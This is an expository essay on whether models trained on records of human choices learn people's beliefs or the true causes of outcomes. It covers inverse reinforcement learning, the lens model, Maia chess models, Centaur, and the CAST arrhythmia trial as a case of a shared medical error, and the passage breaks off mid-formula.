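# Whether models trained on human choices learn people's beliefs about outcomes or how outcomes actually come about

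## What a record of choices contains and what it leaves out

Many machine learning systems learn from records of what people chose, such as the routes drivers took, the drugs doctors prescribed, or the answers raters preferred. A person's choice depends on what they want and on what they believe each action will bring about, and those beliefs can be wrong. A model trained on such choices might therefore learn people's beliefs, including the mistaken ones. It might instead learn how outcomes actually come about, or some mixture of the two. The difference matters once someone uses the model to advise people and not just to predict their choices.

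*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a navigation project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate what travellers value in a route, using a function with 360 million parameters. Recommendations based on that function improved a global measure of route quality by 16 to 24 percent. Suppose that many drivers in such a dataset avoid a certain bridge. Their trips would look the same whether they dislike the bridge or mistakenly think it is jammed at that hour.

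### The parts of a choice

Economists and machine learning researchers describe choices in the same terms. A situation, s (technically a "state"), is what the person faces when choosing, such as a patient's condition or a position on the road. An action, a, is one of the available options, and the result, s', is the situation that follows. A reward function, r, represents what the person wants by giving each result a numerical score. A policy, π(a|s), is the probability that a person or a system takes action a in situation s.

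The actual mechanism, p(s'|s,a), is the true probability that action a in situation s leads to result s'. The believed mechanism, q(s'|s,a), is the probability the person assigns to that result when choosing. Some authors call it the person's internal dynamics or internal model. A person has a blind spot if q leaves out a cause, an effect or a risk, or is systematically wrong about one. Much of economics assumes that q equals p, an assumption called rational expectations.

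A person who always took the option with the highest expected value would do the same thing every time in the same situation, and real people don't. The usual way to allow for this is the softmax choice rule. First compute the expected value of each action, using the person's own probabilities:

U(s,a) = Σ q(s'|s,a) × r(s,a,s'), summed over the possible results s'

Then make the probability of each action proportional to the exponential of that value:

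π(a|s) = exp(β × U(s,a)) / Σ exp(β × U(s,a')), summed over the available actions a'

The number β sets how closely choice follows value. At β = 0, the person picks at random, and when β is large, the person almost always takes whatever looks best. Rawat and Rust show that two different accounts of choice lead to this formula. In the economists' version, the person always takes the best option, but judges it partly on private considerations that the record leaves out. If those considerations follow an extreme value distribution, the choices look random to an observer in exactly the softmax pattern. In the machine learning version, the chooser receives a bonus for varying its behaviour.

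Some choices matter mostly for what they make possible later. For these, U gives way to a value that looks ahead:

Q(s,a) = Σ q(s'|s,a) × [r(s,a,s') + γV(s')]

Here V(s') is the value of being in situation s' and choosing by the same rule from then on. The factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts the future. V also depends on the believed mechanism, so that mechanism now enters the calculation at every step.

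The actual mechanism p appears in none of these formulas. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) concludes that a record of situations and actions indirectly encodes the results the person expected, which may never have occurred. The paper gives the example of projectiles, which people judge more by Aristotle's physics than Newton's because they tend to underestimate or ignore inertia. Someone can play a stroke that is sensible given those beliefs and hit the ball into the net. Choices can still reflect the facts indirectly, because past results may have shaped q. How well they do so is an empirical question.

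### Two treatments

In a made-up case, a doctor chooses between two treatments for the same illness and cares only about survival, so r is 1 if the patient lives and 0 if the patient dies. Treatment A saves 90% of patients and treatment B saves 95%, but the doctor believes that A saves 96% and B saves 92%.

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual survival (from p) | 90% | 95% |
| Survival the doctor believes in (from q) | 96% | 92% |
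| Share of patients who receive it, at β = 50 | 88% | 12% |

The last row follows from the softmax rule. With two options, the log-odds of choosing A over B equal β times the difference in believed value, or 50 × (0.96 − 0.92) = 2. The odds are e², or about 7.4 to 1, so the doctor picks A about 88% of the time. A doctor with the same goal and β who knew the true figures would have log-odds of 50 × (0.90 − 0.95) = −2.5 and pick A about 8% of the time.

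The doctor's goal and arithmetic are both fine, but the practice saves about 90.6% of patients, while giving everyone B would save 95%. The difference of 4.4 percentage points is the doctor's regret, which measures how much worse the choices turn out, on average, than the best available ones.

### Three kinds of data

Suppose the doctor treats 1,000 patients. A record of only the doctor's choices would contain about 881 prescriptions of A and 119 of B. Those counts follow from q, r and β. If A actually saved only half of its patients, but the doctor's beliefs stayed the same, the record would not change.

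A record that includes outcomes as well as choices also shows how many patients survived, about 793 of the 881 on A and 113 of the 119 on B. The survival rates of 90% and 95% can then be estimated from the record, provided that there was no confounding, meaning a hidden influence on both treatment and survival. There would be confounding if, for instance, the doctor kept B for the healthier patients. Rawat and Rust write the probability of a record like this as a product with two factors for every step, π(a|s) and p(s'|s,a). When beliefs may differ from facts, the believed probabilities q are part of the first factor, and the actual probabilities p are the second. A model that fits only the first factor does not use the outcomes, even when they are in the file. A log that follows one person from situation to situation contains outcomes even if nobody labelled them, because each new situation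 is the result of the last action.

The remaining kind is a comparison, in which a doctor is asked which of two treatments is better. No patient receives either one, so the answers don't record whether anyone survived. If the doctor judges treatments by the survival the doctor expects from them, the two-option softmax rule applies unchanged, and the doctor would favour A in about 881 of 1,000 such questions.

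*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) divides methods that learn from recorded behaviour into two families: those that learn how an expert acts and those that infer why. Imitation learning uses records of situations and the actions people took in them, sometimes with the results, to train a policy that reproduces the behaviour. It need not assume that the actions were good, and the policy is not generally expected to outperform the people it copies.

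Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses the same kind of record to infer a reward function that would explain the choices. This requires an assumption about how people choose, including what they believe their actions lead to. A planning or reinforcement learning algorithm can then use the reward function to compute a new policy, possibly for conditions the people in the record never faced.

### Causal diagrams and how correct data can mislead

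In the example, the doctor is wrong by assumption. One might object that a practising doctor sees results every day, so q should drift towards p. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) reviews the research on whether it does, most of which uses causal diagrams.

A causal diagram has a node for each variable and an arrow from X to Y if intervening on X may change Y directly. The arrows cannot form a loop, so the diagram is called a directed acyclic graph. A missing arrow is a stronger claim than an arrow, because it rules out a direct influence. The diagram distinguishes P(Y|X), the probability of Y among cases where X is observed, from P(Y|do(X)), the probability of Y if someone sets X from outside. A person choosing an action needs the second probability. We write q(s'|s,a) for the probability, according to the person's own diagram,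 that doing a in state s leads to s'.

Three-variable diagrams show why data may fail to correct a belief about causes. A chain, X → Y → Z, and a fork, X ← Y → Z, imply the same pattern of correlations, so observation alone cannot distinguish them. Yet changing X can alter Z in the chain, while in the fork it alters neither of the other variables. Ambuehl and colleagues distinguish between predicting and acting. A wrong diagram is sufficient for prediction if it implies the right correlations. Only the true diagram is safe for someone who wants to foresee the effects of every possible intervention, though a wrong one may do no harm if its errors concern variables that the person cannot change or does not care about.

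*Causal Narratives* (Charles and Kendall, 2025) gives a small dataset in which the damage can be computed. The choice is BLUE or GREEN, and the outcome Y is ON or OFF. All four combinations are equally common, so Y is ON half the time whichever colour one picks. A third variable, Z, takes a special value only when the choice is BLUE and Y is ON. The true causal diagram is therefore choice → Z ← Y, called a collider, and the choice has no effect on Y.

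Someone could read the same table as a chain, choice → Z → Y. Z has its special value in half of the BLUE cases and in none of the GREEN ones. Y is ON in every case where Z has that value and in one third of the others. On this reading, the chance of ON is ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅓ = ⅔ after BLUE and ⅓ after GREEN, so BLUE seems to double the chance of success. The frequencies are all correct, and the error comes entirely from one arrow pointing the wrong way.

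The same mistake can happen in medicine. A doctor who sees fever as the step between illness and death may rank a drug that lowers fever above one that saves more lives. Ambuehl and colleagues report a bound from Eliaz and colleagues for a similar case, in which a researcher asks whether salt shortens life and uses blood pressure as the intermediate step. Even if salt and lifespan are uncorrelated, fitting the chain from salt through blood pressure to lifespan can produce an inferred correlation as high as 0.5. With a long enough chain of such markers, the inferred correlation can come arbitrarily close to 1.

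### What people do with data in experiments

Charles and Kendall tested whether people actually reason like this. They showed subjects tables like the one above, with abstract labels so that nobody brought prior opinions, and told them that no hidden variable played a part. Subjects then set how often to choose each colour. They earned more for ON than for OFF and paid a cost that rose as they moved away from an even split, so an even split was best in a table where the colour had no effect. Many moved away from it before anyone had suggested an interpretation, and about half of these first choices leaned in the direction that the chain implies.

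A story that spelled out the chain pushed choices further in that direction. In tables where GREEN produced ON two thirds of the time and BLUE only one third, the chain story still led many subjects to favour BLUE, the same mistake the two-treatment doctor makes. When Charles and Kendall asked people to write advice for later participants, about half of the advice described a causal relation that did not exist.

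Ambuehl and colleagues have a reservation about an earlier version of this experiment, in which the stories ended with a plain instruction to choose one option more often. The instruction alone moved choices about as much as the full stories did. Charles and Kendall reply with tables that contain no correlations on which a story could be based, and they conclude from subjects' behaviour there that neither inattention nor a wish to please the experimenter explains the effect. The dispute doesn't affect the first choices, which subjects made before reading any story and which are better evidence of what people believe on their own.

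People also misread much simpler tables. In a typical study from the review, subjects see data on 120 patients. Of the 100 who took a medication, 80 recovered, and of the 20 who did not, 16 recovered. Recovery is 80% in both groups, yet the average subject infers that the medication works. This inference may be more reasonable than it looks. In a similar experiment by Ng and colleagues, participants spontaneously assumed that the untreated patients had stronger immunity or a milder illness, which would explain equal recovery rates even if the drug worked. Real hospital data might well contain unrecorded differences like these.

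People also make the opposite error of underestimating real effects. In data the review discusses, Ambuehl and Huang found that many subjects perceived real effects of yes-or-no variables at about a quarter of their true size. If the doctor in the example saw B's true 5-point advantage as 1.25 points, they would give B to about 65% of patients under the softmax rule at β = 50, compared with 92% if they saw the full advantage. Such underestimation weakens the preference for the better option without reversing it. The error also depends on the type of variable. Rehder found no detectable difference between average estimates and the true values for continuous variables, which carry more information per case.

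The best evidence on the other side is *Choice with Competing Models* (Ambuehl and Thysen, 2025). Subjects chose between two advisors, each with a causal model of how an investment leads to a payoff, and could check the models against charts of the actual correlations. Three fifths consistently rejected models that contradicted the data. Another fifth caught only the errors that show up in simple correlations, where no third variable is held fixed, and the last fifth made no consistent use of the data. Tripling the stakes did not change these results.

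Ambuehl and Thysen's subjects did much better than those in Charles and Kendall's study, probably because of the task. They were given rival explanations and only had to check whether a predicted correlation was there, whereas a person at work mostly has only their own explanation. Other studies in the review fit this reading. When Coenen and colleagues let people intervene freely on a three-variable system, they chose correctly between two candidate diagrams 87% of the time. Lagnado and Sloman's subjects watched 50 trials of a noisy system, then chose among five diagrams, and did no better than chance. People learn causal structure better when they can intervene, when they see the order of events, and when the system has little noise and few causes for each effect.

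Most of these are short laboratory sessions with modest payments, so they are weak evidence of how large an experienced professional's errors would be. *Heterogeneous Beliefs and School Choice Mechanisms* reports a survey of families applying to schools. Their beliefs about the chances of admission differed from the actual chances, and those beliefs predicted which schools they applied to. Experience doesn't always correct mistaken beliefs. Schwartzstein showed in theory that people who never attend to a variable may never find out that it matters, and may become more confident about the variables they do track. Hanna and colleagues then observed this pattern among seaweed farmers, even though the farmers had a strong incentive to understand their own crop.

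A person's own choices can also hide the error. In *Subjective Causality in Choice*, Ellis and Thysen model people who use a subjective causal diagram to infer what each option will lead to, and whose choices in turn affect what they infer. The standard illustration is Spiegler's Dieter's Dilemma, which Ambuehl and colleagues retell. A woman mistakenly believes that a harmless symptom causes her disease, and a supplement masks the symptom but doesn't affect the disease. While she skips the supplement, the symptom and the disease occur together, so she concludes that the supplement must help and starts taking it. If she always takes it, the correlation disappears, so she concludes that it is useless and cuts down. When the supplement is cheap enough, she settles on taking it some of the time.

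The story assumes that she never checks directly whether the disease is rarer on days with the supplement. The choices of Ambuehl and Huang's subjects shifted in the directions the theory predicts, but by much less than it predicts. Their stated beliefs did not exactly fit any single diagram or weighted mixture of diagrams, but they were about three times closer to the best-fitting mixture than random beliefs would have been.

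## What a model learns by copying choices

The simplest use of a record of choices is to train a model that predicts the next one. Machine learning researchers call this behavioural cloning, and it is the basic form of imitation learning. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, usually by minimising

L = −(1/N) × Σ log π̂(a|s), summed over the N recorded choices

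where π̂ is the model's own policy. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, L is smallest when π̂ equals π, the policy of the people in the record.

A copy that reaches this point reflects the combined effect of q, r and β, and it reflects the actual mechanism p only to the extent that p has shaped q. For the doctor with two treatments, a perfect copy consists of one number, the log-odds of 2 in favour of treatment A. Either a mistaken belief or a fee for prescribing A could have produced that number.

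A record also contains less information than π itself. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis contrast imitation learning with knowledge distillation, where one network trains on the probabilities another network gives to all the options. An imitator trains only on the option the person chose. A single patient's file records "A" rather than "88% A", so the copy has to pool many similar cases to recover the percentage. Pooling can also average out a person's day-to-day inconsistency, and psychologists noticed decades ago that this could make the copy better than the person.

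### Copies of expert judges

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes traced the idea to 1923, when Henry Wallace, later vice-president of the United States, suggested using linear models to work out what goes on in the mind of a corn judge. The best-known test came from Goldberg's *Man versus Model of Man* (1970), which used ratings by 29 clinical psychologists. Each had judged the same 861 psychiatric patients on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic, working only from each patient's 11 scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Every patient had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis.

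For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear regression that predicted the ratings as a weighted sum of the 11 scores, without using the diagnoses. He then measured how well the ratings and the regression's predictions each correlated with the diagnoses. The average correlation was 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for their regressions, and 86% of the regressions did better than the psychologist whose ratings they were fitted to. When Goldberg fitted the regressions to a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, they still did better in 72% of the comparisons.

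The copies had no information about outcomes that the psychologists lacked. Goldberg's explanation is that a person who sees the same profile twice may rate it differently because of boredom, fatigue or distraction, while a regression always gives the same answer.

The lens model equation makes this explanation precise. Hammond, Hursch and Todd introduced it in 1964, and Tucker rewrote it in the form that Goldberg used:

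r_a = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

The equation compares two linear regressions on the same cues (here, the test scores). One predicts the person's judgments and the other predicts the actual outcomes.

- r_a is achievement, the correlation between the judgments and the outcomes.
- R_e is the predictability of the environment, the correlation between the outcomes and the best linear prediction of them from the cues.
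- R_s is the judge's consistency, the correlation between the judgments and the best linear prediction of them from the cues.
- G is matching, the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions. It equals 1 if the judge gives the cues the same relative weights as the environment does.
- C is the correlation between the parts of the judgments and the outcomes that the two regressions leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge makes good use of something the regressions miss, such as an unrecorded symptom or a telling combination of scores.

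The judge's weights represent the believed mechanism, q, and the environment's weights represent the actual one, p, so G measures how closely q matches p. Goals hardly matter here because the psychologists were rating patients, not deciding what to do with them.

Suppose R_e = 0.7, R_s = 0.8, G = 0.9 and C = 0. The judge's achievement is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.504. Replacing the judge with the regression on the judge's own ratings sets R_s to 1, which also removes the last term of the equation, so the copy scores G × R_e = 0.63. A regression fitted to the outcomes would score 0.70. The copy scores 0.126 higher than the judge because it removes the judge's inconsistency, but 0.07 lower than the regression fitted to outcomes because it keeps the judge's wrong weights.

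If C is above zero, the copy also loses some valid knowledge. With these figures, the judge would beat the copy once C exceeded about 0.29. Goldberg's psychologists averaged well below that, at C = 0.08, with G = 0.68, R_e = 0.46 and R_s = 0.77. The best linear formula reached 0.46, so copying closed about a sixth of the gap between the typical psychologist and that formula.

### How much the copied weights contribute

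A copy might do well because it captures the expert's understanding of which cues matter most. Dawes tested this by comparing copies with models built without it. For each of five datasets, he and Corrigan generated 10,000 linear models with random weights. They fixed only the sign of each weight in advance, so that a higher test score, for instance, always counted in a student's favour. They also tried weighting every cue equally.

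| Task | Judges | Copies of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Student grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
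| Value of ellipses in a laboratory task | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Each figure is a correlation with the true outcome. The copies always beat the judges, but random weights did about as well as the copies on average, and equal weights did better every time. In the faculty-rating study, which Dawes first published in 1971, an admissions committee assessed applicants to a psychology department, and faculty members later rated 111 of the students. The committee's correlation of 0.19 is based on only 23 of the 111, because its rating scale changed from year to year. That row is therefore weak evidence about the committee, but the pattern across all five rows is more convincing.

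Part of the reason is that different weighted sums of the same cues tend to agree closely as long as the signs match. If X and Y are uncorrelated and equally variable, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate at 0.80. A judge who knows which cues to look at, and in which direction they point, therefore supplies most of what a linear model needs. In these studies, the cues and their directions were roughly all that the copies retained about the actual mechanism. The finer weights added little and sometimes made predictions worse.

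Even that much can fail to reach the final judgment. Dawes describes a study by Einhorn in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded the features they saw, and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived. The features did predict survival once a regression fitted them to the actual survival times. The doctors could see the relevant facts but combined them badly, and a model trained on their severity ratings would learn the bad combination. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, put the benefit of copying in that study at −0.01. ("Bootstrapping" is the older name for replacing judges with models of their judgments.)

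*Determinants of linear judgment*, a meta-analysis by Karelaia and Hogarth, suggests that Goldberg's finding is typical but that the gain is often small for experts. The 2007 version covers 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers, with almost 320,000 judgments, and the 2008 journal version covers 249 tasks. In the 2007 version, average achievement was 0.55, and a copy of the average judge would have scored 0.64. Average matching was 0.81 and average consistency was 0.80. Copying helped most where the outcome was predictable and the judge was inconsistent, and less where judges had experience or had to find the cues themselves.

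Kaufmann and Wittmann left out studies that gave judges feedback or a chance to learn, which kept their analysis closer to working conditions. Across 52 tasks, replacing judges with their copies raised the correlation with the outcome by 0.07 on average, and the copies did better than the judges in 42 tasks. The average gain was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts (95% confidence interval for experts: −0.07 to 0.10). The difference fits the lens equation if experts are already fairly consistent, because copying them would then remove less noise. However, Kaufmann and Wittmann see no clear evidence that expertise makes a difference.

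Karelaia and Hogarth also found that people's weights moved closest to the real ones when someone explained the task to them, for example by telling them how strongly each cue relates to the outcome. They found no evidence that seeing the outcome after each judgment helped. After allowing for differences between tasks, they found that experts' weights did not match the real ones better than novices' did, though experts applied their own rules more consistently. A copy of an experienced judge may therefore be a cleaner record of that judge's beliefs without being a better guide to the facts.

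### Copying mistakes in chess

Neural networks can copy much more detailed habits than a linear regression, which can reproduce only a weighted sum. Chess is a good test of this because the rules are fixed and strong programs can identify many mistakes. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a network based on the chess program AlphaZero but trained on human games from the website Lichess, whereas AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. Maia has separate versions for different levels of player. It predicts a move directly from the position, without searching through possible continuations as most chess programs do.

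Each version was best at predicting the moves of players rated near those it had trained on, and its accuracy fell steadily as the players' ratings moved away in either direction. The lowest accuracy was 46%, when the version trained on players rated 1900 predicted the moves of players rated 1100. Stockfish and Leela, two chess programs that play far better than people, predicted at most 46% of moves at any human level tested.

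Nearly everyone who plays rated chess knows the rules and wants to win, so weak and strong players differ mainly in what they expect to follow from a move and how reliably they act on it. Each version of Maia, trained on human games from a different skill level, had its peak accuracy at a different level. This is good evidence that each version had learned the habits of its own level, including the errors. If training had only taught Maia which moves are best, every version would have predicted strong players best. The project also trained another network to predict when a player will blunder.

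*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate versions with one model that takes both players' ratings as input. It predicted moves better than the earlier versions for almost every combination of ratings and for most levels of move quality. The model has to represent what players at many levels would do in the same position, and it uses the ratings to select among these policies.

Maia doesn't explicitly model how a player thinks. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) uses it as the baseline for a method that tries to model players' reasoning, and its title reports a 25% improvement. A model can predict people's choices accurately without modeling their reasoning, but the result suggests that some assumptions about how people think can help it do so.

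### Copying choices in psychology experiments

Centaur extends the same approach to a wide range of human decisions. In *A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition*, Binz and colleagues (2025) started with Llama 3.1, a 70-billion-parameter language model already trained on a large body of text, and trained it further on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments. The experiments included more than 10 million choices by more than 60,000 participants, in tasks such as gambling, memory and learning from reward. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than the original Llama did, and in almost every experiment it also beat models that psychologists had designed for that kind of task. It still predicted well when the researchers changed the story around a task.

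The transcripts often include results, such as how many points a participant won on each trial. Binz and colleagues scored Centaur only on the words that recorded a participant's response, not on predicting the points. Centaur could still use past results to predict the next choice, and so learn how people react to wins and losses. If people typically give up on a slot machine too soon after a bad run, a model that copies them well will also give up too soon, even though the payouts are in the transcript.

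Critics doubt that good predictions make Centaur a model of the human mind. *Centaur: A Model without a Theory* (Bowers and colleagues, 2025) reported that it could recall up to 256 digits in a short-term memory task, where people manage about seven. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur Truly Simulate Human Cognition?*, changed the instructions so that a person who followed them would always give the same response. Centaur still tended to favour the answers participants had given under the original instructions.

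Both results show that Centaur can depart from human behavior on experiments unlike those in its training data, though neither contradicts its accuracy on similar ones. The memory result probably comes from Llama, the original language model, which can repeat long strings of digits and was trained on too little human forgetting to stop doing so. Llama was also trained on a great deal of text about how the world works before it was trained on any of the experiments. Where the recorded choices leave gaps, a model like Centaur may therefore rely on facts or mistakes it learned from text. It is then hard to determine how much of its answers comes from the participants' beliefs.

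### When a copy can beat everyone it copied

Maia's developers say in its documentation that its versions play above the ratings of the players they trained on. They attribute this to each version making the average move for players at that level. In *Transcendence*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worked out when a model that imitates many people can outperform each of them.

Suppose that all the players contribute equally to the record. A perfect copy that picks moves with the same frequencies as the group will, in any position, score the average of what the players would score there. It can't beat the best player overall, because an average can't exceed its highest member. The copy can do better if it favours the most common moves more strongly than the group does. The usual method is to lower the temperature, τ, which changes the probability of each action to

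π_τ(a|s) = π(a|s)^(1/τ) / Σ π(a'|s)^(1/τ), summed over the available actions a'

At τ = 1 nothing changes. As τ approaches 0, the copy always takes the most common action, which amounts to a majority vote.

Suppose a position has one good move and six bad ones, and players choose the good move 40% of the time and each bad move 10% of the time. A copy at temperature τ = 1 also chooses the good move 40% of the time, while a copy at a very low temperature always does. If the 60% who go wrong all choose the same bad move instead, the copy at τ = 1 still chooses the good move 40% of the time, but the low-temperature copy never does. Lowering the temperature works like taking a vote among the players, which removes scattered errors but reinforces an error that most of them share.

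Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by training chess models on games between players rated below a cap. At low temperature, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 played at about 1500. A model capped at 1500 did not clearly outperform the players it was trained on. The researchers attributed this to less variety in those players' games, which left fewer differing errors for the vote to cancel. Much of the successful models' improvement came from a small share of positions where avoiding a bad move made a large difference.

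Goldberg's data show an early version of the same effect. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists raised this to 0.35, though four individuals still did better than the averaged ratings. A regression fitted to the averaged ratings had a correlation of 0.33 with the diagnoses, so copying brought no further improvement once averaging had removed most of the noise.

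The lens equation also indicates how far the psychologists shared their mistakes. Averaging their judgments raised consistency from 0.77 to 0.89 but matching only from 0.68 to 0.72. If each psychologist had started with a matching of 0.68 and their weighting errors had been independent, averaging 29 of them would have raised matching to about 0.98. This simple calculation suggests that the group shared nearly all of the misweighting. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning from Cronbach and Gleser that if judges hold common misconceptions about a piece of information, a simulation of them will also give it the wrong weight.

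Lowering the temperature can make a copy worse than the person it imitates. For a single softmax chooser, raising π to the power 1/τ has the same effect as replacing β with β/τ. In the example of the two-treatment doctor, setting τ to one half doubles the log-odds in favour of A from 2 to 4, so the copy prescribes A to about 98% of patients instead of 88%. Survival falls from about 90.6% to 90.1% because the doctor, by choosing inconsistently, gave some patients the better treatment by accident, and the copy does so less often.

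### An error that doctors shared

People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, many doctors prescribed drugs such as encainide and flecainide to suppress the extra beats, mistakenly believing that this would prevent deaths. They regarded the beats as a step on the way to death, much as the doctor in the earlier example regarded fever. But the beats could be mainly a sign of a damaged heart, in which case suppressing them might do nothing for survival.

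The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested the belief directly. It enrolled people who had survived a heart attack and whose extra beats had already responded to one of the drugs, then randomly assigned them to that drug or a placebo. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt et al., 1991) reported the results after an average of ten months.

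| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from all causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |

The drugs suppressed the extra beats, but patients who took them died more than twice as often, and most of the additional deaths came from the heart rhythm problems doctors had hoped to prevent.

Nobody appears to have trained a model on the earlier prescriptions, but such a model would have recommended one of these drugs for patients with frequent extra beats after a heart attack about as often as doctors prescribed them. If most doctors treated such patients, a model sampled at low temperature would have recommended the drugs to all of them. Data from more doctors would have made the model's estimate of common practice more precise, but it would still have recommended the drugs. At the death rates in the trial, giving the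 drugs to 1,000 patients like these would lead to about 48 additional deaths in ten months.

Individual doctors had little chance of discovering the problem from their own patients. A doctor who treated 20 such people for ten months would expect between one and two deaths with the drugs and fewer than one without them. Some deaths are expected after a heart attack anyway, and a doctor who gave every patient the drugs had no untreated group for comparison. The actual mechanism produced evidence all along, but no single doctor got enough of it in a usable form to change q.

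The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial early, in 1989, and prescriptions of both drugs then fell sharply. Doctors had changed their beliefs about the drugs, whose effects on the heart were the same as before. A model trained to copy prescriptions from after the trial would therefore have recommended the drugs much less often than one trained on prescriptions from before it.

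## Inferring goals while assuming people know how the world works

The copies described so far reproduce whatever mistakes went into the choices. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) might avoid this by inferring the goal behind the choices. If an algorithm could infer from prescriptions that doctors want their patients to live, a planner could use accurate survival figures to pursue that goal and drop the treatments that don't serve it. This works only if the algorithm infers the right goal, which depends on what the researcher assumes the doctors believed.

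### How maximum-entropy IRL works

Ng and Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in 2000. Their method searched for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour scores clearly higher than every alternative. Records of real behaviour are noisy and people sometimes choose badly, so researchers moved to probabilistic methods. Ziebart and colleagues published one of the most influential, maximum-entropy IRL, in 2008 and refined it in 2010.

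As Rawat and Rust describe the method, the researcher first picks features of each situation and action, such as minutes driven or tolls paid. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, r(s,a) = Σ θ_k × f_k(s,a), and the algorithm has to find the weights θ.

1. Guess a set of weights.
2. Solve for the policy that a softmax chooser with those weights would follow. The algorithm computes Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ × Σ p(s'|s,a) × V(s'), where V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s,a)), and makes π(a|s) proportional to exp(Q(s,a)). The weights absorb β, so it no longer appears.
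3. Run that policy forward to find how much of each feature it would accumulate on average.
4. Compare these averages with the ones in the record and adjust each weight: θ_k ← θ_k + α × (average in the record − average under the policy), where α is a small step size. Go back to step 2 until the averages match.

If the recorded drivers pay less in tolls than the simulated ones, for example, the weight on tolls goes down.

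The name comes from another way of deriving the same algorithm. Many policies match the recorded averages, and Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most random one, because this choice adds no assumptions beyond the averages. That policy is the softmax policy, and its weights are also the ones that make the recorded choices most probable. In an early test on taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, the method correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes in data held back from training.

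The algorithm uses a mechanism in two places. Step 2 models how the person weighs the options, which depends on the believed mechanism q. Step 3 computes what happens when someone follows the policy, so it should use the actual mechanism p. Standard practice uses p in both steps. Sometimes the researcher already knows p, as with a simulator for a car, an example from Steinhardt and Evans's 2017 essay on IRL with wrong assumptions. Otherwise the researcher estimates p by counting how often each result followed each action in the record.

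Some later methods don't specify a mechanism and instead learn directly from recorded transitions, each consisting of a situation, an action and the next situation. These "model-free" methods still assume that the person had accurate expectations, because they average over recorded results, which came from p. Rawat and Rust point out that this assumption is implicit.

Adversarial IRL (Fu et al., 2018) addresses a related problem, in which a learned reward reflects peculiarities of the training environment. A simulated four-legged robot trained with an earlier method failed completely after the researchers disabled two of its legs, while one trained on their reward could learn a new gait. But their method also learns from transitions that actually occurred, so it protects against a change in the true dynamics p but not against a false belief q about them.

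### The same assumption in economics

Economists had been working on nearly the same problem since the 1980s, under the name dynamic discrete choice. In Rust's estimation method, an outer loop tries values for the reward parameters, and an inner loop solves for the policy that each set of values implies. The method keeps the values that make the recorded choices most probable. Under the extreme value assumption, the equations for Q, V and π are the same as in maximum-entropy IRL, and Rawat and Rust call the two approaches "nearly isomorphic".

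The main difference between the fields is that IRL researchers usually use the reward function to train a machine to do a task, while economists use it to predict what people would do under conditions that have never existed. Gillingham and colleagues, for example, estimated Danish car buyers' preferences from how they behaved under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and then calculated what would happen if the government lowered the tax.

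Economists also openly assume rational expectations, which IRL researchers tend to assume without saying so. Under this assumption, a person's beliefs, q, equal the actual outcome probabilities, p, so a researcher with enough data can estimate p separately and use it as the person's beliefs. Some assumption of this kind is necessary because choices alone do not determine both beliefs and rewards. Rawat and Rust cite two studies, from 2006 and 2026, in which a model that assumed rational expectations and was fitted to the control group of a field experiment accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour would change. These studies tested predictions of behaviour, so a model could pass with the wrong account of people's motives, as long as the experiment did not change any false beliefs they held.

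Rawat and Rust themselves call rational expectations a strong assumption. In a 2025 study of professional tennis players, Rust and his colleagues attributed the players' suboptimal serving to distorted beliefs about which serves win games. If professionals misjudge their serves after thousands of repetitions, with each result visible within seconds, doctors who wait months to see the results of their decisions may well misjudge them too.

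### The two treatments again

The doctor in the earlier example believes that 96% of patients survive with treatment A and 92% with treatment B, and so prescribes A to 88% of patients. The true survival rates are 90% for A and 95% for B. A researcher has estimated these rates from the record of 1,000 patients.

Suppose the researcher counts survival as 1, sets β = 50, and lets the reward function include a bonus, b, for prescribing A. The bonus stands for anything the doctor might like about A apart from survival, such as convenience or a fee. With the true rates, the predicted log-odds of choosing A are

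50 × (0.90 + b − 0.95)

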